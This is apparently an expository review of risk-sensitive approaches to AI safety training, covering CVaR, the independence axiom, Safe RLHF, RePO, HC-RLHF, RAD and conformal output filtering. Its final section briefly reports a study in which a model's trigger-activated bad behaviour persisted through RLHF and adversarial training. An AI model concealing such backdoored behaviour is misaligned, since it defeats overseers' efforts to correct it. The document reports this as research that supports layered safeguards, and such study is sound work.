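Suppose a test reveals whether the second patient has the complication before treatment begins. Comparing whole plans in advance, the doctor prefers the plan that uses X, which scores −5 against −5.44 for the plan that uses Y. If the test then comes back clear, she faces the same choice as with the first patient, and she prefers Y. She has learnt nothing about either treatment, and she knew from the start that her choice would matter only if the test came back clear. Before the test, she would have given up as much as 0.43 of reward to make Y unavailable, though in 95% of cases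 she would then have wanted it back.

*Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls a risk measure time-inconsistent if it ranks one prospect as less risky than another but later reverses the ranking, and notes that reapplying the same static measure each period can cause this. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging under Dynamic Expectile Risk Measures* (2021), the seller of a stock option plans two periods of hedging with a static CVaR. Because the seller will not want to follow the plan in the second period, the method underestimates the capital needed by 6%.

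This problem hardly affects an ordinary chat response, because no new information arrives while the model is writing it. A trained policy also doesn't normally replan partway through. It follows the rule fixed in training, even where the same criterion would reject that rule if applied later. The problem is more serious for medical treatment, driving and agents that use tools.

A nested measure, which applies CVaR at every step, avoids the reversal. The doctor first values the choice after a clear test (0.25 for Y, 0 for X), then applies CVaR to the test itself. Y's plan scores −4.88 and X's scores −5, so she chooses Y both before and after the test. But Y's plan scored −5.44 when she applied CVaR once to the whole-episode rewards, although those rewards have the same probabilities in both calculations. A nested measure's result can therefore depend on when the patient's luck is revealed.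 It can also be more pessimistic than the static measure. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives a two-step example in which the worst half of runs have an average penalty of 3, while the nested CVaR at the same level is 4 because it uses the worse transition at both steps.

Almost no risk measure has both properties. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) reports that Kupper and Schachermayer proved this in 2009 for convex measures that depend only on the distribution of rewards. Only the *entropic risk measure* family can be applied step by step and stay consistent. (Convexity means roughly that spreading a bet never makes it look riskier.) *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that if the measure must also be coherent, which means among other things that doubling every reward doubles the measure's value, only the mean and the worst possible outcome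 remain.

### Exponential utility as a middle position

For a reward $Z$ and a caution level $\lambda > 0$, the entropic measure is

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\lambda(Z) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda Z}\big].$$

It ranks gambles exactly as the expectation of the utility $-e^{-\lambda z}$ would, so it satisfies all four axioms while treating bad outcomes with extra severity. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write it with a parameter β that equals −λ here, and give its approximation for mild caution:

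$$\mathrm{Ent}_\lambda(Z) \approx \mathbb{E}[Z] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[Z].$$

As λ goes to zero the measure becomes the mean, and as λ grows it approaches the worst outcome.

At λ = 1 it ranks Y above X for both patients, as independence requires. For the first patient, Y scores 1.06 and X scores 0. For the second, Y scores −7.0046 and X scores −7.0051, because the complication dominates both scores. A learning algorithm working from samples would have difficulty detecting that second difference.

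Choosing λ is no easier than choosing α. In the two-policy example, the entropic measure ranks A above B once λ exceeds about 0.012, and above about 0.091 no improvement in ordinary episodes could reverse that ranking. A developer therefore has less than a factor of ten between the λ at which the disaster starts to decide the ranking and the λ at which no ordinary gain can outweigh it. The right λ also depends on the reward's units, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the ranking as doubling λ. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis applied the formula to uncertainty about the environment itself. In their option-pricing experiment, a caution level of 0.001 made the policy overly cautious, while 0.01 and 0.1 gave behaviour close to that from ordinary training, which is the opposite of the order the theory suggests.

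Economists object more generally to putting all caution into the shape of a utility curve. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin which strongly suggests that such curves cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. Under exponential utility, for example, someone just cautious enough to refuse an even chance of losing 100 or winning 110 must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 or winning any sum. This matters less for catastrophe than for everyday caution, because a developer who is relaxed about small losses can give the disaster a very low utility and leave the rest of the scale unchanged.

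### Allais's and Buchak's case against independence

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection to independence in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953). The objection consists of two choices, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Choice | Cautious option | Bold option |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 for certain | 500 with probability 10%, 100 with 89%, nothing with 1% |
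| Second | 100 with probability 11%, otherwise nothing | 500 with probability 10%, otherwise nothing |

Allais thought a very prudent person could reasonably take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the bold option in the second. No utility function allows both. The second choice is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of 100 million in each option is replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, this common part shouldn't affect which option the person prefers.

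Many people choose this way. Mongin reports that 46% of the answers in Allais's poll of about a hundred people violated expected utility, and that experiments in the 1960s and 1970s found rates between 27% and 61%. Expected utility therefore fails as a description of behaviour. But Mongin argues that Allais was making a claim about rational people, since his opponents at a 1952 conference in Paris had mostly conceded that the theory does not describe real people. Allais asked only that a rational person rank options consistently, use objective probabilities where they exist, and prefer an option that gives a better chance of reaching every level of prize. Those requirements do not imply independence, and CVaR's rankings never contradict them.

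CVaR doesn't quite reproduce Allais's choices, though. At α = 0.1 it ranks the certain 100 million higher in the first choice, but it scores both options in the second at zero because each pays nothing in the worst tenth of outcomes. A mixture of CVaR and the mean can produce the full pattern.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed the idea into a general theory. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she argues that a rational chooser has an attitude to risk as well as utilities and probabilities. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* lists the outcomes from worst to best, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and starts with the utility of the worst. It then adds each further step up, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of getting at least that far:

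$$\mathrm{REU} = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } x_i)\big)\,\big(u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big).$$

With $r(p) = p$ this is ordinary expected utility. With $r(p) = p^2$, a benefit that arrives 80% of the time gets a weight of 64%. Buchak's example is a choice between a dull job with utility 4 and a start-up that yields 1, 4, 6 or 7 with probabilities 20%, 50%, 29% and 1%. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly above the job's 4. Under the squared weighting its value falls to 3.10, so a cautious person takes the job.

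If Allais's prizes of 100 million and 500 million are worth 1 and 2 units of utility, the squared weighting gives the bold option in the first choice a value of 0.99, just under the certain prize's 1. In the second choice, it gives the bold option 0.02 and the cautious one 0.012. The weighting therefore favors the certain prize in the first choice and the bold option in the second, which matches both of Allais's choices.

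CVaR fits the same formula if the reward is the utility and $r$ is zero up to a probability of 1 − α, then rises in a straight line to 1. The spectral risk measures of the first section correspond to functions $r$ that curve upwards. Buchak's theory therefore gives a philosophical defence of the risk measures that some developers want to use in training. It also shifts the argument from formulas to axioms, and she proves that the choosers it describes satisfy a strictly weaker set of axioms than expected utility requires.

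She must also answer the objection that people who choose this way can be led into a sure loss or can turn down a sure gain. A related argument derives independence from principles about choices made in stages, like the doctor's. According to Mongin, the economist Mark Machina replied that not all of these principles are sound. One could hold, for instance, that a risk already survived may still count in a later decision. That is easier to accept for Allais's gambler, who may regret giving up a certain fortune, than for the doctor, who would be giving a patient the worse treatment because of a complication he turned out not to have.

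Another response is to keep expected utility but describe the outcomes differently. A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists this alongside rejecting expected utility and calling the choices irrational. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 100 million may be worse than winning nothing in a lottery that would probably have paid nothing anyway. For training, this would mean scoring an outcome partly by what the system could have done instead.

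### The reward hypothesis and harm that builds up

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the field's version of the claim that a utility is enough. Under his *reward hypothesis*, any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward received over time. Bowling and colleagues worked out what this requires.

The four axioms already guarantee some reward. If $u(h)$ is the utility of everything that has happened so far, the reward for the next event is the change in utility it brings. But such a reward may depend on the entire history, and reinforcement learning usually wants a *Markov* reward, computed from the latest event alone. Bowling and colleagues prove that this needs a fifth axiom, which holds exactly when the utility of an event $t$ followed by a future $h$ breaks up as

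$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

The first event contributes its own reward and may discount what follows, but it may not reverse the ranking of possible futures.

Whether an action causes severe harm can depend on what came before it. Suppose two drugs each help a patient but kill in combination. Giving the second drug is better than giving nothing if the patient is untreated, but much worse if the patient has already had the first. A reward that considers only the drug being given now cannot express both facts. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, and provides algorithms for checking whether a given task has one. The usual fix is to include the relevant history, such as a list of drugs already given, in the reward function's input. RLHF for single chat responses avoids the problem because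 its reward model scores the whole response.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss goals that involve risk. In one example, a system first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If the goal penalises variance heavily enough, the best policy adds 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty with this goal to the fifth axiom and resolve it by letting the reward depend on the earlier result. That change alone would not let an expected reward reproduce CVaR's general ranking of gambles, because CVaR violates independence even when there is only one step.

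They also find that a goal with a separate limit, such as maximising one reward while keeping the expected value of another above zero, can break independence. An option that violates the limit loses to one that respects it. But if both are mixed with a sufficiently safe outcome, the first may come within the limit and win on the main reward. So by the theorem's standard, a hard limit on harm is as suspect as CVaR.

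### A reward that nobody measured as a utility

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem guarantees that a suitable utility $u$ exists for anyone who accepts the axioms, but not that an RLHF reward model has learned it. Measuring $u$ requires asking people about gambles, like the one about a one-in-a-million fatal error. The people who compare responses for RLHF are not asked such questions, and their choices reveal little about how much worse the rejected response is. The theorem therefore gives no special reason to use the average of a reward learned from those choices.

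Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, accept this criticism but keep the average. They propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and training the reward model so that differences between its scores match those amounts. They prove that, given enough data, maximising the mean of this reward selects the model the developer most prefers, assuming the developer's preferences between whole models satisfy axioms like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

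Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five people, on conversations from two public datasets. All the payments were hypothetical. The people reported that naming an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer per example than choosing. On held-out examples, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because the test used the same kind of data the first model was trained on. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of response quality.

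It is unclear whether people can value a catastrophe this way. Whitfill and Slocum show two judgements drawn at random from the high and low ends of their scale. The high one, at 6.34, was for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer to a question about data structures. The low one, at 0.13, was for a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family". The first is worth about 50 times as much as the second. The developer who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal error needs a scale that reaches about a million times the value of an ordinary improvement.

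## The view that harm should be limited by a separate constraint

Scoring harm and helpfulness on one scale requires deciding how much helpfulness outweighs a given harm, and a developer may not know how many good answers are worth one fatal error. Supporters of a separate constraint try to avoid this decision by scoring harm separately, setting a limit on it, and training the model to be as helpful as it can within that limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models, and the later methods described here all modify its method.

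### Separate labels for help and harm

In an ordinary comparison, an annotator chooses the better of two responses. If a user wants to know how to make an illegal drug, a detailed recipe is the more helpful response and a refusal is the less harmful one, so the annotator has to decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more. Dai and colleagues have annotators judge the two qualities separately. Annotators first mark every response as safe or unsafe, and a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm, privacy violation and terrorism. They then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

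Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). Dai and colleagues also ran conventional RLHF on single preferences between the same responses. The resulting model became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset of labels that the same group published. The dataset contains 333,963 safety labels on about 100,000 distinct question-and-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two qualities. The prompts come from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, and annotators marked 55% of the pairs unsafe. Annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was more harmful,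 where guessing would give about 50%.

A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* $C$ learns from the harm labels. Since comparisons leave the zero of the scale arbitrary, Dai and colleagues add the safe and unsafe labels to the cost model's loss. For a more harmful response $y_w$ and a less harmful one $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

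where $s$ is +1 for a response that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the scale a meaningful zero.

These terms also affect what a high cost means. A cost of 3 corresponds to roughly a 95% chance that an annotator would call the response unsafe. A crude insult that everyone recognises could therefore have a higher cost than a subtly wrong drug dose. The cost partly measures how obvious the harm is, which may have little to do with how bad it is.

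### A limit that becomes a price

Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a limit on every response: maximise the average reward while keeping $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every response the model might give. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replace it with a limit on the average,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

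where the developer chooses the margin $d$. To enforce it, they use a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a penalty per unit of cost that changes during training. The policy learns to maximise $R - \lambda C$, while λ rises whenever the average cost is over the limit and falls whenever it is under.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also take images, spells out the update:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \epsilon\,\lambda_k\, J_C,$$

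where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, estimated by a moving average, and ε is a step size. If λ is 1, ε is 0.1 and the average is 2 over the limit, λ rises to 1.22. If the average is 2 under the limit, λ falls to 0.82.

At any given moment, the policy is maximising an ordinary average. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes Safe RLHF this way, with $R - \lambda C$ as a new reward. For a given λ, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by this reward, as in ordinary RLHF. A developer who guessed the final λ in advance and kept it fixed would, in theory, end up with the same policy. Safe RLHF therefore still trades help against harm at some exchange rate. The developer sets an acceptable average cost, and the algorithm finds the rate that produces it.

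A separate constraint is still useful if limits are easier to choose than rates. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. Values of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even 1 and 2 gave worse results than an adjustable λ. Since a fixed λ can reach the same optimum in theory, the advantage probably comes from finding a better value or from adjusting it as the model changes. Researchers haven't settled on adjusting λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

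Dai and colleagues applied their method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. This is stronger evidence than the CVaR experiments offer, because people judged the results. But the researchers collected new attack prompts before the second and third rounds, so some of the improvement may come from better data. The final model also still gave a harmful response about one time in 40, on an evaluation set that includes many prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

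### Safe answers that offset dangerous ones

A limit on average cost has the same weakness as an average reward. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a model that answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. They call this *safety compensation*. A model can give harmful answers and still meet the limit by becoming even more cautious on questions where it was already safe.

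A limit on average cost is least effective against rare harms. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.5. If its other answers stayed at that level, a response that occurred once in 10,000 times would need a cost of about 125,000 to raise the average to zero. No plausible response would have a cost that high, since a cost of 5 already means "almost certainly unsafe".

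Peng and colleagues also looked for the problem in training. They picked prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not make the model any safer on these prompts, because the average was already within the limit. Across the full set of these experiments, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe near the end of training with Safe RLHF.

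Their method, *rectified policy optimisation* (RePO), counts only costs above zero. It replaces $C$ with $(C)_+$, which equals the cost when the cost is positive and zero otherwise, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C(x,y))_+\big] = 0.$$

Safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones. The costs −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. During training, responses with a cost of zero or less are scored only on helpfulness, while unsafe ones also receive a penalty. The penalty's weight λ rises with the average positive cost and never falls.

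A language model that samples its text cannot strictly meet this limit, because it gives some probability to every possible response, including unsafe ones, so λ would keep rising forever. Peng and colleagues cap λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for the smaller Llama3.2-3B. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO maximises the ordinary average of $R - \lambda (C)_+$. That objective satisfies the independence axiom, so a defender of the average could accept RePO as a better-designed reward without treating harm as a separate constraint. The objective also resembles the threshold formula for CVaR, except that RePO's threshold stays at the boundary between safe and unsafe instead of moving with the distribution.

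The table compares the two methods. Helpfulness is the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Model and method | Helpfulness | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
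| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO did better on every measure. The two safety columns use different prompts as well as different judges, so the drop from 96% to 72% does not measure the cost model's error. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with the public model from Safe RLHF's first round, which had not had the two later rounds of attack prompts and retraining. The Llama comparison is fairer because they trained both versions themselves. RePO aims for zero unsafe responses, but GPT-4o judged more than a quarter of its answers unsafe with either model.

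### A limit that holds with high confidence

Developers estimate a model's average harm score from a limited number of responses, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, which splits the prompts into a training set and a set held back for a final test.

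During training, the method adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average and requires the sum to stay below the limit. With a batch of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts, the formula would add about half a standard deviation. This margin makes the model more likely to pass the test. It also discourages widely spread costs, although unusually safe answers raise the standard deviation just as unusually dangerous ones do.

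The finished model then answers the $m$ held-out prompts. From the average $\bar C$ and standard deviation $S$ of its costs, the method computes

$$U = \bar C + \frac{S}{\sqrt m}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. Suppose $m$ is 4,000, $S$ is 10 and δ is 0.1. The bound then lies about 0.20 above the average, so with a limit of zero an average cost of −0.3 passes and −0.1 does not. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep using the old model. Under the method's assumptions, the probability of returning a model whose true average cost breaks the limit is at most δ.

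In 30 trials with a small model and δ set to 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials would pass without a failure about 4% of the time. In a separate test with five limits between 0 and −12, Safe RLHF broke the two strictest and HC-RLHF met all five, but this was a single run. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46, Safe RLHF's on 29, and the rest tied.

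The guarantee covers only the average cost, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. A model whose costs are −10 and 5 in equal numbers averages −2.5, which is well within a limit of zero. The guarantee also requires that users send the same mix of prompts as the training data contains, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. And HC-RLHF leaves the safe and unsafe labels out of the cost model's loss, so zero on its scale need not match the line annotators drew between safe and unsafe, which makes a guarantee about a limit of zero harder to interpret.

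The t-test also assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which may not hold when disasters are rare. Suppose nearly every response has a cost of about −1 and one in 10,000 has a cost of 20,000. The true average is about +1, which is above a limit of zero. But there is a 67% chance that none of the 4,000 test responses is a disaster and the model passes, even though the method is meant to keep the error rate to at most 10%. Chittepu and colleagues offer an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality but requires a known maximum cost. With a maximum of 20,000, that bound would be about 340 above the sample average, so the method would return no model.

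### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which Chittepu and colleagues introduced in March 2026, limits the whole distribution of costs. It compares the new policy with the reference policy using *first-order stochastic dominance*, an idea from economics and statistics. Zhang, Li and colleagues also build risk into the constraint, but they do it step by step as the response unfolds.

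Write $Q_\pi(q)$ for the quantiles of the new policy's costs and $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ for those of the reference. High values of $q$ now mark the worst responses. The new policy's costs are stochastically smaller if

$$Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

In other words, for any given cost, the new policy is no more likely than the reference to exceed it. Suppose five responses from the reference have costs of −4, −1, 2, 5 and 20, and five from the new policy have costs of −6, −2, 1, 4 and 12. The new policy has a lower cost at every rank, so it satisfies the constraint. If its worst response had a cost of 24 instead of 12, it would violate the constraint, even though its average cost would still be slightly lower than the reference's (4.2 against 4.4).

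A policy that passes this dominance test is at least as good as the reference on the mean, on CVaR at every level, and on every spectral risk measure. Even Allais, who rejected the independence axiom, accepted dominance as a requirement of rational choice. If training could guarantee dominance, developers could agree that the new policy is safer than the reference without agreeing on α.

Most pairs of policies fail the test in both directions, however, because each does better at some quantiles. Chittepu and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much the new policy improves. They add up the gaps at the quantiles where it does better and require the total to reach a threshold κ:

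$$G_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine which quantiles matter most. The table lists several choices of $w(q)$ at the settings used in the experiments, with the weight each puts on a median response and on a response at the 95% quantile.

| Risk measure | Weight $w(q)$ | At the median | At the 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
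| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | $2q$ | 1 | 1.9 |
| Power | $3q^2$ | 0.75 | 2.71 |
| Exponential | $3e^{3q}/(e^3-1)$ | 0.70 | 2.72 |
| CVaR of the worst tenth | 10 above $q = 0.9$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 10 |

### Gaps in the other direction

The formula rewards improvement and ignores deterioration. Suppose the new policy costs 12 less than the reference at the lower 90% of quantiles and 50 more at the worst 10%. With equal weights,

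$$G = 0.9 \times 12 = 10.8,$$

which meets a threshold of 10. The average cost has fallen by only 5.8, since the worst tenth adds back 5, and the average cost of the worst tenth has risen by 50. Linear weights give 9.72 and narrowly reject the policy, but they would accept one that was 13 better at the lower quantiles and just as bad at the top.

CVaR weights rule out both policies, because neither improves anything in the worst tenth. But they can still allow a policy that worsens CVaR if it lowers cost in one part of that tenth and raises it in another. For example, a policy whose cost is 25 lower between the 90% and 95% quantiles and 40 higher above the 95% quantile has a weighted gap of 12.5, which meets the threshold, but its CVaR is 7.5 worse.

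Chittepu and colleagues prove a guarantee that accounts for this. Let $\rho_w$ be the spectral risk measure with weights $w$, applied to costs, and let $G_w^{\mathrm{rev}}$ be the weighted total of the gaps where the new policy does *worse*. Then

$$\rho_w(\mathrm{ref}) - \rho_w(\pi) = G_w - G_w^{\mathrm{rev}} \ge \kappa - G_w^{\mathrm{rev}}.$$

The risk measure falls by the full κ only if the reverse gaps vanish. Chittepu and colleagues write that these gaps typically approach zero as training proceeds. They report the difference between the two totals, which does not show how large the reverse gaps were.

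The training rule gives some reason for doubt. A response earns extra credit for each quantile that its cost does not exceed, in proportion to how much lowering that quantile would increase $G_w$. Where the new policy is already worse than the reference, lowering the quantile slightly leaves the gap at zero, so responses earn no credit for it apart from a small smoothing term. These are the quantiles that most need to improve, though they may still do so as a side effect of training on the others. A developer could instead require $G_w - G_w^{\mathrm{rev}} \ge \kappa$, which with CVaR weights is a limit on CVaR.

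RAD's limit is also relative to the reference policy, so a rare disaster that the reference policy already produces can persist. Because the method pools costs across prompts, harm can move from one kind of user to another without changing the overall cost distribution.

### Results with RAD

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, using the BeaverTails data and three random seeds. They set κ to 10 for RAD and the average-cost limit to −10 for Safe RLHF. These settings required about the same improvement because the reference model's average cost was close to zero. They used the cost model from training to classify responses to the BeaverTails test prompts as safe or unsafe.

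Another test used HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that were not part of training. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two responses was less harmful. The last column shows the number of wins, ties and losses for each version of RAD against Safe RLHF.

| Method | Share of safe responses | HarmBench: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.55 | – |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 | – |
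| RAD, equal weights | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| RAD, power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| RAD, CVaR | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |

With CVaR weights, the share of unsafe responses fell from 7% to 3%. The improvement seems to come from the weights rather than from comparing whole distributions, since RAD with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF. A version that targeted value at risk at the 90% quantile did worse, with 12% of responses unsafe and a spread of 10 percentage points between seeds.

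The CVaR version lowered the cost of the worst tenth of responses compared with Safe RLHF but raised the average cost, and both differences were several times the variation between seeds. Training on the tail therefore produced a different policy from training on the mean, as supporters of tail objectives would expect. The CVaR version was also less helpful, with its responses scoring higher than Safe RLHF's under the reward model less than half the time, whereas the power and exponential versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

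The evidence from HarmBench is weaker. The CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 24.9%, but each figure has a spread of about 7 points, so this version may be no safer than Safe RLHF on unfamiliar prompts. The power version has the clearest lead, with 30.4% wins and 20.7% losses, and spreads below 3 points.

The experiment also provides little evidence about rare harm. CVaR covered the worst 10% of responses, but only 3% of responses were unsafe by the end, so the cost model already classified about 70% of the responses in that tail as safe.

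## The view that rare harm has to be caught outside training

Tail objectives, corrected averages and cost constraints all learn from sampled episodes. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 responses is missing from almost every training batch, so the algorithm usually has no example of it to learn from, whatever formula it applies to the rewards. Milder failures may teach the model something about the severe one, but a developer can't be sure they resemble it closely enough. Some safety researchers therefore put the protection outside training, in rules for releasing outputs, filters, human review, and limits on how people may use the system.

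*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites evidence that training alone is unreliable. The International AI Safety Report 2025 concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested a model whose bad behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. RLHF, fine-tuning on harmless answers and adversarial training together failed to remove the behaviour.

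### Independent layers

Engineers in nuclear power and other dangerous industries usually assume that any single safeguard will sometimes fail. In the *Swiss cheese model*, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Dung and Mai compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, the ten all fail together only once in ten billion cases.

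Separate layers also make rare harm easier to test. To learn how often a model recommends a fatal drug dose, a developer has to wait for it to do so. But pharmacists could write 1,000 fatal recommendations to test a filter. If the filter stops 990 of them, and the model makes such a recommendation once in 10,000 responses, about one response in a million will be a fatal recommendation that the filter misses. The developer can estimate this rate without observing a one-in-a-million event, although the estimate assumes that the pharmacists' examples resemble the model's own mistakes.

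Results like these can go into a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies have also adopted the language of layers. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that OpenAI described its strategy as a "layered safety stack".

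Human review and limits on use protect people differently from filters, by reducing the damage a failure can do even when nobody knows how often the model fails. If a pharmacist must approve every prescription, for example, the pharmacist can reject a wrong dose from the model before it reaches a patient. The strictest limit is to withhold the model.

### Choosing a release threshold

A typical filter scores each output and blocks those above a threshold, which developers often set by judgement. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which proposes a certified filter, notes that existing guardrails lack formal guarantees. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose the threshold so that a tail measure of harm stays below a stated limit.

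Their method starts with a *calibration set* of $n$ prompts. The model writes several candidate responses to each prompt, and people rate the harmfulness of every candidate, with a refusal counting as zero. An automatic scorer also rates them. For a possible threshold $\theta$, the method keeps the candidates whose automatic score is below $\theta$ and records the highest human score among them. Raising $\theta$ can only add candidates, so this score never falls.

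Each threshold now has a list of $n$ worst scores, one per prompt. The developer picks a quantile-weighted risk measure, such as the CVaR of the most harmful tenth, and computes it from the list. Call the result $\hat R(\theta)$. Like HC-RLHF, the method adds a margin because the sample is limited:

$$\hat R^{+}(\theta) = \hat R(\theta) + z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\theta)}{\sqrt n}.$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is about 1.645. The term $\hat\sigma$ measures how much the scores in the tail vary. If it equals 1, the margin is about 0.02 with 6,000 prompts and 0.12 with 200.

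The method then selects the highest threshold for which $\hat R^{+}$ is within the limit at that threshold and at every lower one. If the limit is 0.25 and $\hat R^{+}$ is 0.14, 0.24 and 0.33 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the method selects 0.4.

Once the system is in use, it generates responses to each new prompt until one has a machine score below the threshold, and releases that one. No more human ratings are needed. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer disagrees badly with people, because calibration then sets a stricter threshold, which causes the system to reject more responses.

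The expected number of responses generated per prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{P(\text{pass} \mid x)}\right],$$

and a few difficult prompts can dominate it. If 90% of prompts have a 95% chance of passing on each try and the rest have a 5% chance, the average is about 2.9 responses per prompt, and the difficult tenth accounts for two of them. The system also needs a maximum number of tries, after which it refuses. During calibration, a prompt with no acceptable candidates counts as a harmless refusal, so the guarantee doesn't cover a system that keeps trying until something passes.

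Chen and colleagues tested the method on toxic language. They took 10,000 prompts, had Llama 2 7B write 40 responses to each, and kept up to 32 after removing poor or repetitive ones. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing, with limits between 0.15 and 0.35 on the CVaR of the worst half, quarter or tenth. In every setting, the measured risk on the test prompts stayed within the limit. The method also needed fewer responses per prompt than two older ways of computing the bound, and fewer still when the automatic scorer agreed better with the reference ratings.

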